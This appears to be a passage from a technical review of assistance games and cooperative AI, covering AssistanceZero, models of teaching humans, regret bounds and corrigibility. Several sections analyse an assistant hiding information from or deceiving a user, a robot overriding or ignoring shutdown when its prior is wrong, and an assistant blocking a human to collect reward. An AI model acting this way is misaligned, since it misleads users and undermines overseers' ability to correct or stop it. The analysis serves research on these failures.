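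Early in training, the clearest pattern to learn is that placing or breaking a block is usually a mistake. A block that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. An assistant that has not yet learned to predict the house is rarely that accurate, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced the noise but changed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

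### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search to play chess and Go. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on θ, so the network has to predict the human's action and θ.

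The network takes in the history $h$ of states and actions and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each assistant action.
- The value head estimates the total future reward. It plays the part of $V(s,b)$, with the history in place of the belief.
- The reward-parameter head predicts θ. In Minecraft, it gives a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations.
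- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The reward-parameter head outputs 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for every possible house. This loses information, such as that a house's walls are probably all the same height. But the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that one location, so these numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward of a single action. If the assistant gives a block a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward for placing it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

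Each simulation of the tree search starts from the current history. The search picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R) + c\,π(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(h,a')}}{1 + N(h,a^R)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of that action so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted θ. It continues until it reaches a history it has not visited before. There the value head estimates the rest, and the search uses this result to update the averages along the path. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

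The search estimates the rewards for the two players' blocks differently. For the human's block, it uses the prediction of θ made after her action, because she knows the goal and her choice is evidence about it. If she puts glass where the network predicted stone, glass probably belongs there. The assistant's action provides no evidence about θ, so for its block the search uses the earlier prediction, which is less noisy.

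Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss with five terms:

$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& λ_1 D\big(π^{\text{search}} \,\|\, π\big) + λ_2 \big(\hat V(h) - G\big)^2 - λ_3 \log \hat p(θ \mid h) \\ &+ λ_4 D\big(\hat p(θ \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(θ)\big) - λ_5 \log \hat p(a^H \mid h) \end{aligned}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, $G$ is the discounted reward the team went on to earn, and the λs are weights. The first term trains the policy head to match the search, and the second trains the value head. The third rewards good predictions of the true θ, which is available in training because the program chose the house. The fifth rewards good predictions of the human's actions.

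The fourth term keeps new predictions of θ close to those made when the game was played. Without it, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing this term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlapped. An assistant without memory contributed nothing, as expected if it must infer the goal from a series of actions.

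Predicting the goal is not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal-prediction term to their best PPO assistant, its share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. The advantage seems to come from planning with the predictions. This planning matters mainly in training, because the finished assistant did just as well when it used the policy head without search.

### Results with a better human model and with people

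The final assistant trained with one of the piKL models, which combine imitation with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants built the way companies build language models. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human helper.

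Neither of the assistants compared with AssistanceZero saved the simulated human more than about five of her 245 building actions. The AssistanceZero assistant saved her 66, built 26% of the house, and left slightly more of it finished. The comparison does not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for language models. That method would have required people to judge single moves, and it is hard to tell whether a step to the left, for example, was helpful.

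Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once each with the imitation assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human helper. The order varied, and nobody knew which helper they had. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

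The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

### What a fixed human policy leaves out

Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the human's policy as depending on the state and θ but not on the robot's belief. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the optimal policies in the cited theorem also depend on the robot's belief, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac include that dependence too.

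In the paperclip game, the human's best action depends on the robot's belief about θ as well as on the state and θ itself. When θ is 0.49 and the robot is uncertain about it, the human should make one paperclip and one staple, for a total value of 51. If the robot already knows θ, it will make 50 of each whatever she does, so she should make two staples, for a total value of 51.02.

AssistanceZero therefore finds a good response to one kind of person, but this may be worse than the best joint strategy for a person and robot. With this form of human model, the simulated person cannot signal more clearly when the robot has misunderstood, or stop signalling once it has understood. The corrections in Minecraft still worked because removing a wrong block is useful whether or not the robot is watching.

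The trained human models are less restricted than the definition. They have memory and partly imitate people who had a helper, so they could learn some of this behaviour, but the planning in the piKL models still does not account for the helper.

Fisac and colleagues assumed that the human knows the robot's belief exactly. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), she estimates it instead, by keeping 100 guesses about it. After each step, she updates every guess as the robot would update its belief, and gives more weight to the guesses that better explain what the robot did. She then uses her estimate to choose an action by the Boltzmann formula.

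In simulated cooking and grid games, this robot became more confident of the human's true preference than robots using two versions of the solver by Malik and colleagues. It also earned the most reward in the largest kitchens. One of those versions assumed a perfectly rational human, though, so it was bound to perform poorly when the human's choices were noisy.

The human's estimate of the robot's belief also settled slowly, taking about 80 steps at β = 10 and 260 at β = 1, and it never settled at β = 0.5. If both players know the robot's starting belief and see every action, the human can calculate the robot's current belief instead of estimating it. The method is useful when she does not know the starting belief, but even then the robot plans as if her estimate were correct.

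### Goals in ordinary language

None of these solvers works directly when θ is a sentence, such as a request to a chatbot. REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues for deciding when to ask a question, cuts the Bellman equation off after one question. It compares two values:

$$V^{\text{act}}(s,b) = R^{\text{act}}(s,b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(s',b') - C_{\text{corr}}\big], \qquad V^{\text{ask}}(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(s',b')\big] - C_{\text{ask}}$$

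$R^{\text{act}}$ is the expected reward of the best reply the language model can generate, minus any penalty for giving it. The second part of $V^{\text{act}}$ applies only if the user can correct a wrong reply. The $C$ terms are penalties for the user's time, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the conversation and belief after her correction or answer.

REVOIR bases its belief on a language model's scores rather than on the probabilities the model assigns to the user's words, because those probabilities also change with typos and text length. Unlike AssistanceZero, REVOIR needs no training, but it must simulate many conversations for each decision.

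*MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer goals without labelled examples. In one of its tests, a helper watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. At every step, the helper has to come up with possible goals by itself. It may have to undo its work if it decides on a goal too early, but waiting too long leaves little to help with.

### Learning a shared code over many rounds

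All the solvers so far need a model of the human or an agreement with her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether two players can learn to work together through repeated play. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees her current preference $θ_t$ and acts, the assistant responds, and both see a reward between 0 and 1.

They measure success by assistance regret:

$$κ \max_{π^H,\,π^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(π^H,π^R;θ_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(π^H_t,π^R_t;θ_t)$$

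The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences, and the second is what the players earned. The factor κ sets how much of the best result they must match. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

If the human and the assistant each have three actions and there are six possible preferences, there are already 19,683 pairs of policies, and the number grows exponentially. As in the modified Bellman update, the first step in reducing this number is to fix the assistant's policy and let the human choose her best action for each preference. The assistant's policy is then like a menu of human actions, each paired with the assistant's reply, from which the human picks the best pair for her current preference.

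Menus have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A new item never adds more value to a long menu than to a shorter one contained in it. Suppose both goals in the block game are equally likely. The item "top, then side" earns 2 under B and 0 under A, so it adds 1 on average to an empty menu. If the menu already contains "side, then top", which also earns 2 under B, the new item adds nothing.

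Submodular problems have good approximate solutions. In the simplest kind, the menu can hold any $k$ items, and an algorithm can build it by repeatedly adding the item that raises its value most. Each addition reduces the remaining gap in value between the current menu and the best one by at least $1/k$. After $k$ additions, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left, which is less than $1/e$, so the menu achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value.

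An assistant's menu must have exactly one reply for each human action, and the simple method can do worse under this restriction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recover the 63% by allowing fractions of items, which makes the problem smooth enough for standard methods, and then randomly rounding the result to an actual policy.

### Two players without a coordinator

In the algorithms described so far, one planner chooses both policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues remove the planner by having the human compute both policies herself and follow her own. The assistant has no knowledge of this calculation and learns by trial and error which response to each human action earns the most reward.

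This approach works if the human rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. The policy she computes changes about $\sqrt{T}$ times. An assistant that must adapt to $p$ changes has a regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is about $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$.

The players can do better if they agree on a code beforehand. Each time the human changes her policy, she encodes the assistant's new policy in a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover the right replies. The regret then falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on this except by logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

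These shortfalls are measured against 63% of the best result. If the best pair of policies earns 0.9 per round, the guaranteed reward per round approaches only 0.57, though the players may do better. The human also has to follow a fairly complicated algorithm, which no real person would do. The assistant's part is more practical, since the assistant only needs to know its own actions and see the rewards.

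### Why 63% is the limit

In one example, a human in a workshop needs one of many tools. She presses one of $k$ buttons, and the assistant responds by fetching one of many toolboxes. The reward is 1 if the box contains the right tool and 0 otherwise. With $k$ buttons, the assistant can use at most $k$ different boxes, so the best policies choose $k$ boxes that together contain as many of the tools as possible.

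This is the maximum coverage problem. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some $k$ boxes contain every tool from the case where no $k$ boxes contain more than slightly over $1-1/e$ of them. An efficient learning algorithm with a better factor than $1-1/e$ could distinguish these cases if we ran it on randomly chosen tools for enough rounds and checked whether it found boxes that cover more than the second case allows. This would be an efficient randomised test with no false positives, so RP would equal NP.

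The result is about the worst case as games get larger. With 20 toolboxes and three buttons, there are only 1,140 ways to choose three different boxes, so a computer can check them all.

The guarantee also requires that preferences not depend on earlier play. Suppose an opponent picks each preference after studying how the human and the assistant have played so far. Because the two randomize separately, the opponent can always find a preference that they identify correctly at most half the time. With ten preferences, nine signals and a reward only for identifying the preference, they earn at least 0.4 less per round than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

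### How a long game differs

In these repeated games, the players learn what each action means. The human's preference can change every round, so earlier rounds don't necessarily reveal what the human wants now. In the kitchen and Minecraft tasks, the human's preference θ stays the same, each action changes what is possible later, and evidence about θ builds up over the whole task.

If θ never changed, the assistant in the repeated game could also ignore the human's signals and try different replies until one earned a good reward. A robot in the standard assistance game can't do this because it doesn't observe its reward.

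The menu idea also becomes harder to use in a long game, because the robot needs a reply to every sequence of human actions. With three actions and ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

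## When the model of the human is wrong

Every value computed so far depends on a model of the human. In the block game, the pragmatic robot earns 2 only if the human chooses her block as a pedagogic human would. The table shows what each pairing of human and robot earns on average when the robot's belief in A starts at 0.2 and both kinds of human are fully rational.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
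|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

At this belief, the literal robot always completes shape B, so it earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with either human. The pragmatic robot replies at the side whichever block the human places. It earns 2 with every human who wants A. But a literal human who wants B puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then takes it as a sign of A and earns nothing. Its average with literal humans is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

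### Which mistake is worse

There are two ways to get the human wrong here: to read a teacher literally, or to read lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the second mistake never earns more than the first, in any game where the players share a reward. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human. The pedagogic human has adjusted her policy to the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human. If $U$ is the expected reward of a pair, with the human named first, then

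$$U(\text{pedagogic},\text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{pragmatic})$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human. The middle one holds because, with the literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one. The pedagogic human doesn't have to be rational, as long as her adjustment doesn't lower the value. In the block game, the four values are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

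Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice, but the theorem only compares the two mistakes with each other. A designer also needs to know how much each mistake loses compared with the right robot for the same person, and the theorem doesn't establish which of those losses is larger. At a starting belief of 0.2, both are 0.4. At 0.3, the pragmatic robot loses only 0.1 with a literal human, while the literal robot loses 0.6 with a pedagogic one. At 0.05, those losses are 0.85 and 0.1, respectively. So the pragmatic robot is the better choice at 0.3 if more than one person in seven is pedagogic, but at 0.05 only if more than about nine in ten are. Above a belief of 1/3, the two robots give the same replies.

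### What happened with real demonstrations

To find out how many people teach, Milli and Dragan reused data from an experiment in which 60 people, recruited online, moved through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which makes sense only as teaching.

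The robots then guessed the reward function from each path. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. This contradicts the theoretical ranking, which puts a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human first. The pragmatic robot did do better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so it lost its advantage because real teachers departed from that model.

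Part of the gap is that some people who were asked to teach didn't. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

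Improving the robot's model of the teacher does not always improve its guesses about the reward. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices predicted people's moves far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model did, yet a robot that used it guessed the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show that better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose a robot considers two goals equally likely. In nine observations, people with the first goal take action $x$ twice and $y$ once, and people with the second take $y$ twice and $z$ four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives $y$ a probability of one third under both goals, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from seeing $y$. A less accurate model, which swaps the probabilities of $y$ and $z$ under the second goal, makes the robot favour the second goal after $y$, which is right two times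 out of three. The less accurate model does better because its error cancels the error in the robot's prior, which treats the goals as equally common when the second is twice as common in the data. This example is rather special, but real robots also have wrong priors.

### The case for the pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The two-by-two table doesn't show this because it averages over goals. With the literal robot and a belief of 0.2, no placement leads to A, so someone who wants A can't get it even with practice. With the pragmatic robot, a side block always leads to A and a top block always leads to B. A literal human who wants A gets it without trying to signal anything. One who wants B fails half the time, but only because she doesn't know that her placement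 matters, and she can learn to use the top if she plays again.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Milli and Dragan measure how well people do on average with the habits they have, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure how well a person could do if she understood the robot. The key question is how quickly people learn how a robot interprets their actions. The block-building example can't answer it because the human behavior in it is computed, not observed.

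### Mismatches in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested mismatches in their kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated four kinds of human and trained a robot for each, then paired every robot with every human. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy |
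|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Success depended far more on the human's behavior than on the robot's assumptions about it. Averaged over the robots, the two pedagogic humans succeeded more than 90% of the time, the rational literal human 70% and the noisy literal human 41%. Only the assumption that the human was literal and noisy did much harm, probably because a robot that expects many mistakes dismisses clear signals as mistakes too. The smaller differences within a row may be due to chance. The robot trained for the rational literal human should do at least as well with her as any other robot, but it scored 70% and another scored 74%. A follow-up with more kinds of error, including a tendency to do nothing, gave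 similar results.

These results fit Milli and Dragan's ordering, since the robot succeeded every time when it read a rational teacher literally and 74% of the time when it read a rational literal human pragmatically. The results also suggest, as Milli and Dragan do, that a designer might gain more by helping people teach than by refining the robot's assumptions. Milli and Dragan add that simpler robots may be easier to teach.

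Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who cooked with two virtual robots. The robot moved first, and the pair had two steps to finish the meal, so neither could succeed alone. Each person played once with each robot at each of four difficulty levels, from two recipes to five. Across all levels, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

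This is thin evidence. The participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background. The researchers told them that one robot was a "student" who expected to be taught and the other an "observer", which may have influenced the ratings and encouraged them to teach. However, many participants described acting the same way with both robots, and one tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either. So at least some people seem to teach even when they know that the robot doesn't expect it. But with a few ingredients and a known list of recipes, it was easy to see which choice was informative.

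### When neither player sees everything

In the games so far, both players see everything except θ. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games where each player sees only part of the world. The value is then no longer a function of the state and one shared belief, and finding the best pair of policies is as hard as solving a general Dec-POMDP.

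The best assistant may also hide things from the person it helps. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. The human is less informed if someone with the fuller observation could have produced the poorer one from it by deleting or scrambling parts, without knowing the true state.

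In the paper's main example, a user wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. She sees a list of the available versions but doesn't know which are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions so that she can pick any that remain.

This example is consistent with the rule that free information never lowers expected reward, although it looks like a counterexample if we consider only a single deletion. A user who doesn't know why an entry is missing has lost information, but one who knows the assistant's whole policy learns which versions work, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge whole policies in this way, every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't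 interfere. The idea of the proof is that a human given the more informative observations can ignore the extra detail and act exactly as before.

Even single acts of interference are unnecessary if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send her messages of any length without penalty. Real messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

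Both results assume that the human follows her part of an optimal pair of policies. If she instead picks what she likes best at each moment, the assistant may have a reason to interfere so that it can learn θ. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her taste in brands. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant can use that when it later schedules jobs for her. This deceives the user, and most users would resent it. The deception is unnecessary if the two can talk freely.

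The Boltzmann formula can also give the assistant an incentive to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, from which she learns which setting is right and how much it is worth, or a summary, from which she learns only which is right. With the summary, the right setting has an expected value of 4, so at β = 1 she picks it 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7. Her average is then only 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

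The summary helps because the modelled human is careless when she knows that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to a long manual being easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length. Which document is better also depends on β. At β = 0.2, the manual earns 3.08 and the summary 2.76, because she is now careful only when she knows that the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues also prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere. An assistant that acted on this would be hiding information because of a modelling assumption, and the Minecraft comparison showed that an approximately Boltzmann model can predict people very badly.

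Their experiment measures the trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one of the numbers for every product, and the assistant sees the other for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the human makes a Boltzmann choice among the rest. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one, in effect choosing for her. When it knows its number for two products, this raises the average value of the chosen product from 1 to about 1.21. As she becomes more rational, hiding products wastes more of what she knows, so the assistant should hide fewer. The assistant should hide more products when it has more private information. When it had none, each product it hid lowered the reward. The simulation covers only one small game and has no real shoppers.

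A person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate beliefs despite the interference, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". Most users of a real assistant don't know its policy, and they can't tell whether its filtering is helpful.

### When people are still learning what they like

The human in an assistance game knows θ from the start. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) drops this assumption and illustrates the consequences with a robot that can make tea or coffee each morning. The person gets 1 point a day from the drink she likes and 0 from the other. If the robot doesn't make a drink, she makes one herself and loses 0.1 points for the effort.

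If she knows her taste, the robot should let her make the first drink and copy her choice every day after that. If she has never tried either drink, this policy is worse than no help. She chooses at random on the first day, the robot repeats that choice forever, and she gets an average of 0.5 a day, when on her own she would soon get 0.9. The robot should instead make either drink for her on the first day, so that she finds out what she likes, let her choose on the second, and copy that choice from then on.

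The value of a situation now depends on what the human has learned as well as on what the robot believes. Chan points out that the coordinator's original POMDP no longer works, because the robot needs a belief about the human's belief. Adding the human's memory to the hidden state fixes this. With $|Φ|$ possible memories, there are $|S| \cdot |Θ| \cdot |Φ|$ hidden states. This number is manageable if the human remembers little, but grows exponentially with time if she remembers everything.

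In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a larger version. In each round, the person requests one of several options, and the robot sees the request but may choose a different option. Only the person then sees how good the result was. If she knows her preferences and only occasionally requests the wrong option, the robot can choose whatever she has requested most often, and its expected number of mistakes stays bounded however long they play.

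This robot can fail badly with a learner. Suppose one option has a known value and the other is better but unfamiliar. She tries the unfamiliar one, has bad luck, and asks for the familiar one. Once her request and the robot's choice agree on the familiar option, she gets no new evidence that could change her mind, so they stay with it forever. Chan and colleagues modify the robot so that it still follows her most frequent request but also tries every option from time to time, less and less often. They prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero if she most often requests the option with the best average result so far.

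A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest for a robot to help. Suppose a person repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure. She never settles on the best option, but the robot can deduce every result from her next request. When the only possible results are success and failure, the robot can then do as well as an ideal learner who sees the results directly.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help people who used different learning strategies. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward, first when it modeled the person correctly and then when it assumed that she already knew her preferences.

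| How the person chooses | Right model | Assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising or uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

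In four of the five cases, the robot that ignored learning did worse than having no robot. (In the last row, the loss with the right model came from imperfect training, since a robot that obeyed every request would have lost nothing.) The wrong model also made the robot overconfident. For three of the five strategies, its belief about the options was worse after five requests than at the start.

A robot with the wrong model of learning can do harm too. But the robot trained for the strategy in the first row helped all four of the imperfect learners at least a little, so a rough model may be enough. In a version where the robot had to choose between acting and watching, it first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what she picked, and finally took over. Chan and colleagues used simple strategies in place of real people, whose learning is surely messier. The options in their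 experiments also never change the state of the world, whereas cooking and building do.

### Preferences missing from the prior

If a preference starts with probability zero, nothing the human does can raise it. Suppose some people in the block game want a third shape, C, which needs both new blocks on top, and the designer never thought of it. Someone who wants C puts her block on top. The robot concludes that she wants B and puts its own block at the side. One block is right and one is wrong, so the team earns 0. It would have earned 2 if the robot had known her goal.

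The value function can't reveal this error because $V(s,b)$ averages only over the preferences in the prior. The robot calculates a value of 2 and receives no reward signal to correct it. It could watch for behaviour that none of its hypotheses explains, but a top block is normal for someone who wants B. In a longer task, the robot could more easily notice a person who kept undoing its work.

An error of this kind can also remove the robot's reason to let people stop it. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has that reason because it is unsure what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot then obeys a shutdown command only because the command is evidence about what is valuable, and that mistakes in the prior or the reward function can make that evidence useless.

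The cleaning robot deferred to its owner, whose β is 1, before throwing away a pile of papers because it put a 10% chance on her needing them. If the designer leaves out that possibility, the robot is certain that clearing the papers away is worth 1 point, and it can explain an attempt to stop it only as a slip. It expects such slips 27% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1. It throws the papers away, and if she needed them, she loses 5 points. The robot also stops deferring if it considers the possibility but puts the chance that she needs the papers below about 5%.

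According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether it is desirable for the robot to treat a shutdown command as evidence. The answer depends largely on whether the person at the switch or the designer who wrote the prior is more likely to be wrong. Carey worries about the designer's mistakes, because the robot's incentive to accept shutdown holds only if the entire prior and reward function are right. He would prefer a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly, but he also describes difficulties with simple ways of guaranteeing this.

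Deference requires more than a sound prior. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game shuts down when it should if certain assumptions hold, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what she has observed. This last assumption fails in the games of Emmons and colleagues. If the robot doesn't know what she has seen, it may attribute her command to a mistake when she has noticed a fire.

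A robot's obedience need not depend on its estimate of θ. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The robot first compares actions by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the value of the task only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can outweigh an order to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind, where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It then replaces the single reward with several, in strict order of priority. A drawback of absolute priority is that a self-driving car built this way would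 have to obey a toddler in the back seat who told it to stop.

### When there may be no single θ

In all these failures, the person has a true θ and the robot fails to learn it. Some philosophers doubt that people have one. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to assistance games, where the robot can be uncertain about which reward function a person has but cannot represent the possibility that she has none. More data would not help, because the robot interprets all of it on the assumption that she has a reward function.

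Suppose a person finds the soup healthier and the sandwich tastier, and cannot say which matters more. If the robot makes her choose every day, she might pick soup on some days and a sandwich on others. A robot that models her as Boltzmann-rational can explain this by inferring either that she values the meals equally or that her β is low. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to the robot. This matters for deference because a robot that thinks a person makes many mistakes has less reason to ask her, so it would be most inclined to overrule her on the choices she finds hardest.

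One repair is to let people decline to choose, and to describe each person by several utility functions. A person rejects an option only if another option scores higher on every function. In one example with two hidden utilities, one option scores 9.5 and 3.1 and another scores 7.3 and 1.8, so the person rejects the second. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.9, which is lower than the first option on the first utility but higher on the second, so the person keeps both. From 100 choices of this kind among 60 options, a program recovered the two hidden utilities, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

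If we carry this over to the Bellman equation, the value of an action becomes a list of numbers, one for each utility, and taking the maximum may leave the robot with a set of actions rather than a single best one. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the difficulty, because the robot must eventually act. It can apply hidden weights, which brings back the single scale. It can also choose arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which is impractical when there are many decisions.

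The objection is weaker when the robot can postpone the hard choice. In the kitchen, it can start on the bread and meat under either utility and ask only when it reaches a step where the recipes differ. The objection is stronger for a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour, most of which nobody will look at.
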